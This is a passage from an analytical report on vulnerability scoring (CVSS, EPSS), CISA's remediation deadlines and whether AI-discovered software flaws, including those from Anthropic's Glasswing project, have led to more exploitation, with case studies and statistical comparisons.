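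Empirical Security compared two rules on attacks recorded over 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher selected 50.7% of all CVEs and covered 74.6% of the attacked flaws, with a precision of about 6%. An EPSS rule with roughly the same coverage selected only 6% of CVEs and had a precision of 47%. The figures imply that attackers targeted about 4% of all CVEs that month (0.507 × 0.06 ÷ 0.746), so the CVSS rule was only about one and a half times as precise as choosing at random. Empirical Security, which trains EPSS, has an interest in the result and tested the model on the same kind of attack data it uses for training.

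Cisco Talos (2026), the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, gives figures for critical flaws in the first half of 2026. About 3,700 CVEs had a CVSS score of 9 or above, but 95% of these had an EPSS score below 5%. Only 32 had an EPSS score of 50% or more, and 25 of those were in CISA's KEV catalog. If a listing by CISA counts as an attack, the two rules compare as follows:

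| Rule | Flaws to fix | In CISA's catalog | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything scored 9 or above | About 3,700 | At least 25 | At least 0.7% |
| Fix those that also have an EPSS score of 50% or more | 32 | 25 | 78% |

The second rule cuts the work by 99%. Its coverage is unknown because Talos does not say how many of the other 3,668 flaws are cataloged. If another 25 were, the second rule would miss half of the attacked flaws that the first rule catches.

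The 78% is also not a fair test of EPSS. News of an attack and the exploit code that often follows can raise a flaw's score, so some of the 25 flaws may have scored highly because attackers were already exploiting them. A fair test has to use scores from before the attacks became known.

A company also can't safely ignore the flaws with low scores. Around 3,515 of Talos's critical flaws scored below 5%. If their true average were 1%, attackers would use about 35 of them within a month, more than the entire group of 32. A large batch of AI-found vulnerabilities can likewise add many attacks, even if each one is unlikely to be used.

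### Testing scores against later attacks

Researchers doubted that CVSS was a good guide to attacks well before AI began finding flaws in bulk. In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci published a case-control study that compared vulnerabilities attackers had exploited with similar ones that had not been exploited, to see whether the exploited ones had higher scores. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was equivalent to choosing which flaws to fix at random. A public proof of concept was a better sign of danger, and an exploit for sale on the black market was better still.

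In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a newer test that avoids the problem with Talos's figures. They reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that each CVE had 30 days after publication and excluded CVEs that CISA had already listed as exploited. They then took the top 5% under each scoring system and counted how many CISA added to its catalog in the next 180 days.

| | Published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
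|---|---|---|
| CVEs compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Selected by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later listed by CISA | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40 flaws from 2025, so CVSS did somewhat better than chance and EPSS did much better, though both missed more than half. EPSS's lead disappeared in early 2026, but the 11 flaws from that period are too few to show whether EPSS had become worse.

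Even the small lead for CVSS in 2026 depended on how the researchers broke ties. Of the 758 places on its list, 589 went to flaws chosen from 1,434 that all scored 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the ones published earliest. Other choices would have caught from one to five of the 11. For 2025, the range was three to nine, so EPSS would have done better regardless. CVSS scores are too coarse to fill a list of a fixed size. According to Empirical Security, a threshold of 9.9 selects 2.3% of CVEs and one of 9.8 selects 10%, so no threshold selects 5%.

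Precision was very low in this test. EPSS's 16 successes in 2025 came from 1,919 selections, a precision of 0.8%, compared with the 47% that Empirical Security reported. The main reason is probably that sensors detect attackers trying to exploit far more flaws than CISA lists. Martinuz and Ceravolo also excluded flaws that CISA had already listed, which were the easiest cases.

Those exclusions show how little time a forecast has to be useful. CISA listed 132 of the 2025 flaws within 210 days of publication, 70 of them in the first week and another 22 by day 30, so more than two-thirds of those 132 were already in the catalog when the main test began. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test with scores from day seven, EPSS caught 23 of the 60 flaws that CISA listed later, and CVSS caught 14.

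Both scores can change, as they did for a flaw published on December 19, 2025. After a week, it had an EPSS score of only 3.5% and a CVSS score of 9.9 from an organization other than the NVD. By day 30, its EPSS score had risen to 63.8%, and the researchers were using the NVD's CVSS score of 8.8, which took the flaw off the CVSS list. CISA added the flaw to the catalog in March.

Koscinski and colleagues judge EPSS more harshly. They found that fewer than 20% of the flaws they studied had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them. *FORGE* (2026) cites two other studies with a similar pattern. A company that waited for a score of 50% would therefore act too late on most of these flaws, but the probabilities may still have been accurate. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being attacked, about 100 will be attacked, all of them with low scores.

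### The European database claim

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a July 2026 paper on the European Union's new product security law, claimed that EPSS and CVSS had both stopped working. Among 1,632 flaws that the European Union Vulnerability Database listed as exploited, those with higher EPSS scores had taken slightly longer to reach the list, with a correlation of 0.15. Of the flaws exploited within a day, 42% had EPSS scores below 10%. CVSS did not separate fast attacks from slow ones either, since in recent years the typical delay was between 3 and 11 days at every level of severity.

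Mayoral-Vilches tested whether EPSS or CVSS scores predict how soon an exploited flaw reaches the list. The data cannot show whether the scores predict which flaws attackers will use, because attackers had used every flaw in the sample. Similarly, a study of only people who have had heart attacks could not show whether high blood pressure makes a heart attack more likely. The data is not an independent European check either, because 1,628 of the 1,632 flaws are also in CISA's catalog, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges.

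The scores all date from around July 1, 2026, even for flaws that attackers had used years earlier. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this favors EPSS, because scores can rise after an attack. But the late scoring date could also produce the strange correlation between high scores and slow attacks. A flaw published in May 2026 could be in the data only if somebody had attacked it within weeks, while one from 2022 might have gone unattacked for years. If the older flaws also have higher scores, because exploit code for them has had longer to spread, the correlation will appear even if EPSS works well.

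The 42% figure also means that 58% of the flaws exploited within a day had EPSS scores of at least 10%, whereas 95% of Talos's critical flaws scored below 5%. EPSS therefore gave many of the attacked flaws much higher scores than usual, though some of those scores may have risen after the attacks. Only the narrower claim holds up, that neither score is a good guide to how quickly attackers will act on the flaws they do use.

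### From scores to deadlines

A probability does not tell a company what to do. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads from a few questions to a recommended action. Koscinski and colleagues describe the version that CISA has used, which asks four questions:

- Is there no sign of exploitation, a public proof of concept, or reliable evidence of attacks?
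- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
- How badly would an attack affect the organization's essential work and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving senior managers. SSVC uses the evidence available now rather than forecasting attacks, so the label can change when an exploit or an attack appears.

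CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued to federal civilian agencies on June 10, 2026, takes a similar approach. It warns that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and an attack. Its deadlines for fixing a flaw depend on whether the flaw is in CISA's KEV catalog, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate every step needed to exploit the flaw, and whether they would gain partial or total control. A system is publicly exposed if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet.

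*HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 16 combinations in a table arranged by type of flaw and by situation.

| Type of flaw | In KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | Not in KEV, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 60 days |
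| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Neither CVSS nor EPSS scores affect the deadlines. An agency that ran Ferry on a server open to the internet would have three days to fix a flaw that gave strangers total control through an automated attack, even if nobody had exploited it yet. It would have 60 days if only its own staff could reach the server. Once CISA listed the flaw as exploited, the deadline would be three days in both cases, and the agency would also have to check whether someone had already broken in.

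Cybersecurity Dive reports that the deadlines take effect on December 7, 2026, and that CISA will consider each year whether to shorten them. Software makers sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, in which case an agency may have to disconnect the system.

The answers are also harder to get than the directive suggests. CISA says that, for every CVE, it publishes everything except public exposure. But Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found CISA's SSVC data for only 45.8% of CVEs on the day of the announcement. VulnCheck sells data that fills the gap.

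### Flaws without scores and attackers without precedent

EPSS scores only published CVEs, so it cannot score a zero-day that only an attacker knows about. In the first half of 2026, 23% of the flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited were attacked on or before the day their CVE was published, too early for defenders to have had an EPSS score beforehand.

The same gap affects most AI findings. Anthropic's dashboard shows fewer than one CVE for every 100 candidates, so nearly all the candidates probably have no EPSS score. If every candidate had a score, the sum of those probabilities would estimate how many would be attacked in a month, which would be more useful than the total number of findings. Some flaws lack a score even after they become public. On October 5, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that appeared in public advisories but had no entry in the CVE list.

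AI could also change attackers' behavior in ways the training data does not reflect. EPSS uses public exploit code as one of its signs, since many attackers have relied on code that others wrote. An attacker who used a model to write exploits cheaply from public fixes, as Lee did with GLM 5.3, would not need to publish the code, and the flaw's EPSS score might stay low until somebody noticed the attacks.

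Cheap AI help could also make faulty public exploits more useful. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *AEAS*, manually checked more than 600 public exploit candidates for 47 vulnerabilities and found that only 51.4% worked as intended. EPSS does not test whether exploit code works, so it may underestimate what attackers can do with that code if they can now use AI to repair it.

Retraining helps the model catch up. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on data from May 4, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. The firm also says version 3 became only slightly less accurate over two years, which is some reassurance about gradual change. But a new version can learn about a new kind of attack only after attackers have used it often enough to leave a record. Martinuz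 and Ceravolo tested version 4, so their results do not show how well version 5 performs.

Even an accurate forecast of whether a flaw will be attacked doesn't show how widely. EPSS could correctly give the same 90% probability to a flaw that attackers will try against a dozen companies and to one that they will use against a million. The KEV catalogs would also list each flaw once. In late October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. That Tuesday, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

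## Whether more discoveries have led to more attacks

In the first half of 2026, the number of new CVEs rose much faster than the number of vulnerabilities newly recorded as exploited. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that organizations published 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months, while VulnCheck added only 10% more flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. If those additions had also risen by 45%, VulnCheck would have added about 650 flaws instead of 495.

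This is evidence against the simplest reading of the fifth premise, in which attackers usually exploit new flaws before defenders fix them, so that more discoveries bring proportionally more attacks. But attackers may start using a flaw months after its publication, and researchers may take even longer to notice the attacks. Other records show a steeper rise in attacks, especially since the summer.

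### Fourteen of 1,061

Garrity also looked at AI-found vulnerabilities separately, combining VulnCheck's list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the combined list, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2% (95% confidence interval).

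Garrity notes that 1.3% closely matches the 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 1.4 includes old flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2026. Mosk's 1% is a better comparison, since it comes from tracking each CVE from publication. That 1% is within the range for AI-found flaws, so there is no sign that attackers particularly favor or avoid AI-found flaws.

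Anthropic's own record is too short to add much evidence. Garrity traced 126 published CVEs to Project Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited one. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about two. A true rate of 0.1% or 4% would also fit the result.

The follow-up period was also short. Among flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalog in those six months, the median time from CVE publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days. If the AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, and had typically been public for 80 days when Garrity counted, the count would eventually rise from 14 to about 28. Some had probably been public for less time, because Anthropic announced Glasswing only in April. Garrity acknowledges that attacks often come to light long after publication.

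VulnCheck's business benefits if customers decide that discovery counts are a poor guide, and Garrity's conclusion that AI discovery has been "overhyped" fits that interest. But security companies can also make money by frightening people, and VulnCheck's catalog is free, so others can check the 14 cases.

A bigger limitation is that the lists include only flaws whose finders credited AI. A criminal who finds a flaw with an AI model has no reason to tell anyone. If someone later detects an attack that uses it, the flaw will probably enter the catalog as an ordinary zero-day. The 1.3% therefore applies to flaws that researchers and companies reported. The rate for flaws that attackers find with AI could be far higher.

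### Google's steeper rise

Google's September report on exploitation trends is more worrying. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news article about the report, gives its totals as 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about 70%, compared with VulnCheck's 10%. Most of the difference comes from the starting point:

| | VulnCheck | Google |
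|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January to June | January to August |
| Compared with | July to December 2025 | All of 2025 |
| Exploited flaws per month, earlier period | About 75 | 10.5 |
| Exploited flaws per month, 2026 | 82.5 | 18 |
| Increase per month | About 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Percentage increase | 10% | About 70% |

VulnCheck's catalog is much broader. A third of the flaws it added were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Google also appears to count only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, so it would leave out a 2022 flaw that attackers first used in 2026.

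The matching increase of 7.5 a month may be a coincidence, because the periods differ. Google's figures include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month. They also include 22 zero-days in August, according to Mascellino.

Zero-days in Google's data rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, or about 9.4 excluding August. Subtracting zero-days from the totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. N-days account for most of the total increase, although zero-days are still the larger group.

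Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and published exploit code than to search for new flaws. Lee's experiment with Firefox patches showed that a freely available model can be used this way. But attackers also had more published flaws to choose from. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that disclosures Google rated high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. N-day attacks could therefore have increased even if attackers had not used AI.

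FIRST, which publishes a yearly forecast of CVE numbers, raised its 2026 forecast from 59,427 to about 66,000 but described the exploitability rate as flat, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Even at a flat rate, the number of exploitable flaws rises with the total. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, the revision would add about 130 exploitable flaws. CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs by late September, already above the revised forecast for the full year.

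Some of the growth in CVEs came from more thorough record-keeping. FIRST attributes the growth partly to AI and partly to a 3,119% rise in CVEs from organizations that issue identifiers when nobody else will, such as VulnCheck. Gamblin (2026) concluded in May, in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, that two organizations' increased output explained almost all of the CVEs above FIRST's earlier forecast. VulnCheck compares exploited flaws with a total that it has helped to enlarge, so the ratio of exploited flaws to CVEs can fall without anyone becoming safer.

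### Measuring the time to exploit

VulnCheck's median time from publication to attack fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but Garrity's other figures do not show a similar acceleration. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, close to the figures Garrity gives for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

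The median can also fall when attackers' behavior has not changed. VulnCheck looks up when the flaws added to its catalog in a given period were published. Suppose attackers use 1% of all flaws, whatever their age, and there are 1,000 flaws from last year and 1,000 from this year. Half of the exploited flaws will be from this year. If this year's total doubles to 2,000, two-thirds of the exploited flaws will be from this year, so the typical exploited flaw will be younger.

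Following each flaw forward from its publication avoids this problem but takes longer. Mosk did this for CVEs published between January 2024 and March 2026, using the CISA and VulnCheck catalogs. Among flaws that attackers eventually used, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was zero days for products of firms that joined Glasswing and 175 days for products of Chinese firms. Mosk thinks much of this gap reflects slower detection of attacks on the Chinese products. Those products are mostly routers and cameras that criminals take over to build networks of infected devices, and few of their exploited flaws appear in CISA's catalog.

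Organizations also use different dates to decide what counts as a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available, whereas Mosk uses the CVE's publication date as the cutoff. If Ferry's maker releases a patch on March 1, attackers strike on March 5, and the CVE entry appears on March 10, Google would count the flaw as an n-day and Mosk would count it as a zero-day. If the CVE entry appeared on March 1 and the patch on March 10, the labels would be reversed.

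### Ghost and BeyondTrust

On February 15, 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw that Claude had found in Ghost, an open-source program for running blogs and news sites. The flaw let a stranger read a site's database. Ghost's maintainers acknowledged the report that day and released a patch the next, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*. The flaw became public as CVE-2026-26980 on February 20, and OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.4.

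Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* reports that the first known attacks came on May 7, 80 days after the patch. The attackers obtained sites' administrative keys and inserted malicious code into published articles. Visitors then saw a ClickFix scam, which uses a fake error message or security check to persuade people to run a harmful command on their own computers. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) cites security researchers at Qianxin XLab, who counted more than 700 affected sites. The owners included universities, financial technology companies and cybersecurity firms.

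The Ghost flaw is the only exploited one among Garrity's 126 Glasswing CVEs, although Anthropic found it about seven weeks before announcing Glasswing. Ghost's maintainers fixed it long before the first known attack, but the owners of the hacked sites had not installed the fix. A tally of patched vulnerabilities would count the flaw as a success from February 16 onward.

Attackers moved much faster against BeyondTrust, whose software lets support staff control other people's computers remotely. Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, discovered a flaw, later published as CVE-2026-1731, that let a stranger run commands without an account. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. The attackers stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

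Neither flaw required a login, so ease of access does not explain why one attack took four days and the other 80. Remote-support software can give an intruder a way into a company's other computers, so it may have been a more valuable target than a blog. Google regards the known attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator and does not yet call them a trend.

In both cases, the known attacks followed disclosure, so finding the flaws may have helped attackers. Keeping the flaws secret would not necessarily have been safer. The Ghost flaw was present in many versions of the program, and a criminal who found it first could have attacked every site running them before a fix existed.

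### Attackers with AI of their own

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first sign of a criminal group using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page. The criminals planned to use it against many victims, but Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped them.

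Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence is mainly the exploit code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented CVSS score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for a script. Google also points to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Models can find such flaws by reading code, and older automated tools tend to miss them.

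The exploit worked only with a valid username and password, so the group would have needed a stolen or guessed login for each victim and could not have accessed every server immediately. The group might still have harmed many people, because stolen passwords are easy to buy.

Some government hackers use AI mainly on flaws that are already public. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyze CVEs and test exploit code. Google thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. Such a group benefits from every published CVE, including those that defenders find.

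By autumn, the signs of AI-assisted attacks were much stronger. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on November 16, says attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones.

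Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October's total would have been about 1,600, at least eight times the spring figure. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Reports can outnumber attacks, however, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

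This rise may have little to do with the number of vulnerabilities that AI has found. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. An attacker with an AI agent can try old flaws and stolen passwords against many more companies in a day. Break-ins could then multiply while the number of exploited vulnerabilities barely changed. VulnCheck's 10% figure and Japan's eightfold rise cover different dates, but they would be compatible even if they covered the same ones.

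### When finding a flaw prevents an attack

The count of AI-found flaws may also be good news, since attackers can't use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, questioned this reasoning in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts everyone who is slow to update at risk.

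Suppose a flaw in Ferry would cause $10 million in losses if attackers found it first. If defenders find and publish it first, attacks on customers who have not updated cause $1 million in losses. If p is the probability that attackers would have found the flaw on their own, leaving it alone causes an average loss of $10p million. Finding and publishing it therefore reduces expected losses only if p is above 10%.

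Past estimates of p fall on both sides of that figure. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied records of more than 4,000 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and phone software. They estimated that a second person independently finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND used data on about 200 privately held zero-day exploits to estimate that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year.

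The two studies probably differ because of what they sampled. Many people look for flaws in popular browsers to earn rewards, so duplicate reports are common, while the owner of a private exploit has reason to choose a flaw that others will overlook. Neither study measured how often attackers would find a flaw, and attackers rarely announce what they find. The chance that someone finds an unfixed flaw also grows with time. At a constant 5.7% a year, it reaches about 25% within five years (1 − 0.943⁵), which would be enough to justify finding Ferry's flaw.

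AI has probably made both estimates too low, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. Mythos Preview may have found flaws in April that an attacker's model would have found by the end of the year. This strengthens the case for finding flaws early and suggests that the same number of fixes does more good when attackers also have capable models.

The $1 million in the example can also change. If Microsoft finds a flaw in its own cloud service and repairs it there, customers have nothing to install and attackers may never see a patch. The figure then falls to almost nothing, and even a small chance that attackers would have found the flaw makes the search worthwhile. Ghost was at the other extreme, because each site's owner had to install the update.

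Rescorla also questioned whether all this searching makes software noticeably safer. He examined how quickly people found flaws in several operating systems as the systems aged, and saw no clear sign that the flaws were running out. The security researcher Dan Geer said in a 2014 speech that removing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has 6,000.

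The method for counting fish in a lake has a variant that works when developers fix flaws between searches. Suppose that they search a program, fix everything they find, and then search again with the same effort. If each search finds the same fraction of the flaws then present, the original total is:

- Total = (first search)² ÷ (first search − second search)

If the first search finds 100 flaws and the second finds 60, the program started with an estimated 100² ÷ (100 − 60) = 250. The developers have fixed the 160 found, so 90 are left. If the second search finds 95, the estimate rises to 100² ÷ (100 − 95) = 2,000, with 1,805 left after fixes. The first search finds 100 flaws in both cases, but that is 40% of the estimated total in the first case and only 5% in the second.

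Such an estimate is hard to make in practice. The formula doesn't work when the second number is larger than the first, as with curl's 18 fixes in June and 22 in October, and this will often happen while AI tools are improving. Even with constant effort, hard-to-find flaws make the estimate too low, as they do when two searches cover the same copy of the software. To measure whether Firefox is running short of flaws, Mozilla would need to wait until it could exclude code added since April, and repeat that month's search with the same model and budget.

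### Mosk's comparison of firms

A more direct test is whether attacks fell at companies that found more flaws. Mosk tested this on the 12 Glasswing launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, using 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 to October 2026. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model. A second group had 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Some of these may have joined when Anthropic expanded the project in June, so Mosk ends that comparison in May.

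Mosk compares how much each group changed after the launch. For example, if disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms and rose by half at the Chinese firms, Mosk would attribute a doubling to the model (3 ÷ 1.5). This removes trends that affected all the groups equally, but it assumes that they would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The table gives the main results.

| Change at Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
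|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.92 points from 1.42% | Down 0.61 points from 1.64% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.78 points from 1.73% (not significant) | Down 1.24 points from 1.89% |
| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.85 points from 1.20% | Down 0.87 points from 1.42% |
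| Number exploited within three months | No reliable estimate | No significant change |

The 120% increase added about 36 vulnerabilities per firm each month to an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the firms were not inflating the total with trivial ones. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about four to 32 per firm each month. The typical delay between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the flaws were newly discovered, not released from an old backlog.

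It is uncertain how much of the 120% increase the model caused. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%, over a shorter period. When Mosk allowed for the Glasswing firms' access to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, the increase relative to Chinese firms fell to about 63%. Oracle was not a launch partner, but its monthly vulnerability count also rose, from 28 before the launch to more than 700 between June and September. It may have joined Glasswing in June or used other tools.

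Finding more flaws did not seem to slow repairs. Mosk looked at flaws that outsiders had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerabilities and passes them to software makers. The Glasswing firms fixed these as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that the firms have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said in May that most of the partners' ten thousand serious findings were still undisclosed, so there may be a backlog that the data don't show.

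After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. Mosk sees this shift to other firms' software as a benefit that spread to companies without the model. The shift could also affect any comparison between the two groups of firms, because the program changed how hard people searched the comparison firms' code.

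### Why the exploited share fell

The study's most striking result is that the share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.42%. This could have happened without Mythos Preview protecting these firms from attack, because the share also falls when the total number of flaws grows. If attackers used 14 of 1,000 flaws before the launch and 14 of 2,200 after it, the share would drop from 1.4% to 0.6% with no reduction in attacks. This 0.8-point drop is close to Mosk's estimate of 0.92 points and well within its margin of error (about 0.1 to 1.8).

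The number of exploited flaws supports this explanation. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. The number of zero-days did not change significantly either, although their share fell sharply. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the evidence for a decline "suggestive rather than established".

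Part of the dilution comes from how flaws are found. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody caught an attacker using it, so those flaws have been exploited by definition. A flaw that a model finds by reading code usually hasn't been. Adding many model-found flaws to the count therefore lowers the zero-day share, even if attackers would never have found those flaws themselves.

If the model had found flaws just before attackers would have used them, the number of zero-days should have fallen. It is too early to rule this out. Before the launch, attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and the Glasswing firms have only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see. The estimate for all flaws exploited within three months is equally imprecise, ranging from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of about 40%.

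The unchanged number is still some evidence against the fear that more disclosures would mean more attacks. The additional flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones when they were disclosed, judging by their average EPSS score, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. If attackers had used the additional flaws at the usual rate, attacks would have risen along with disclosures.

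Mosk argues that attackers have limited time and choose the most promising flaws, so having more flaws to choose from does not let them carry out more attacks. If so, the extra flaws were harmless only because attackers were already busy. An AI agent that does most of the work would remove that limit, and the rise in attacks this autumn may be an early sign of this.

The total number of recorded attacks may have stayed the same because the people who record them have limited time and missed some. Security teams at the Glasswing firms do some of the detecting, and they had far more flaws to watch in 2026. Mosk found the same pattern using only CISA's catalog, which depends less on any one company's reports but also misses many exploited flaws.

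The comparisons end too early to settle the question. Mosk's comparison with the large non-Chinese firms uses flaws published up to May, and the three-month comparison with Chinese firms stops at those published in June. Nearly all of those three-month windows had closed before the British agency saw attacks begin to rise in September. Only the flaws published since then have been available to attackers with cheap AI agents from the first day, and most of the evidence about them will not arrive until 2027.

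## How many systems a vulnerability reaches, and past cases of mass exploitation

Attackers who get to a flaw before defenders fix it still need systems to use it on. The sixth premise of the inference is that they will find enough of them. That depends on the flaw's reach, which has four parts:

- Installed copies = the number of systems that contain the flawed code
- Attackable share = the fraction of those systems on which an attacker could use the flaw in practice
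- Unpatched share = the fraction of the attackable systems that still lack the fix
- Importance = the harm an attacker could do through each system

Multiplying the first three gives the number of systems at risk. Multiplying that number by the average harm per system gives the loss if attackers hit all of them, which they rarely do.

A single medium-severity flaw in a widely used program can cause more harm than hundreds of critical flaws in rarely used ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers find a medium-severity flaw in a program with 50 million copies. Attackers can reach 20% of the copies, and 30% of those lack the fix, so 3 million systems are at risk. At $500 per system, losses could be as high as $1.5 billion. Suppose also that an AI model finds 300 critical flaws, each in a different program with only 2,000 copies. With the same two percentages, each flaw puts 120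 systems at risk, or 36,000 for all 300. Critical flaws give attackers more control, so suppose the loss is $10,000 per system. The total could then reach $360 million, about a quarter of the possible losses from the medium-severity flaw.

The importance of the affected systems can reverse the result. If one of the rare programs ran payment systems with $20 million at stake on each, its 120 systems alone would put $2.4 billion at risk.

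### Counting exposed systems

Researchers usually count attackable systems by scanning the internet. They did this for Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL. OpenSSL lets a computer check whether another is still connected by sending it a short message along with the message's length. The other computer sends the message back. The flawed version did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to those characters in the server's memory.

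In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues sent servers an empty message that correct software should ignore. Flawed servers replied with harmless filler, which identified them without exposing private data. Two days after the flaw became public, the researchers estimated that 2.0 million web servers were vulnerable, or 5.9% of those that offered encrypted connections. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed, let's patch the Internet* (2014) reported that a separate scan the next day found 1.76 million, or 6.0%.

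Two teams rarely agree this closely, and even in this case the first scanner had a bug that recorded servers as safe when a test timed out. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that this gave a wrong result for 6.5% to 10.5% of servers.

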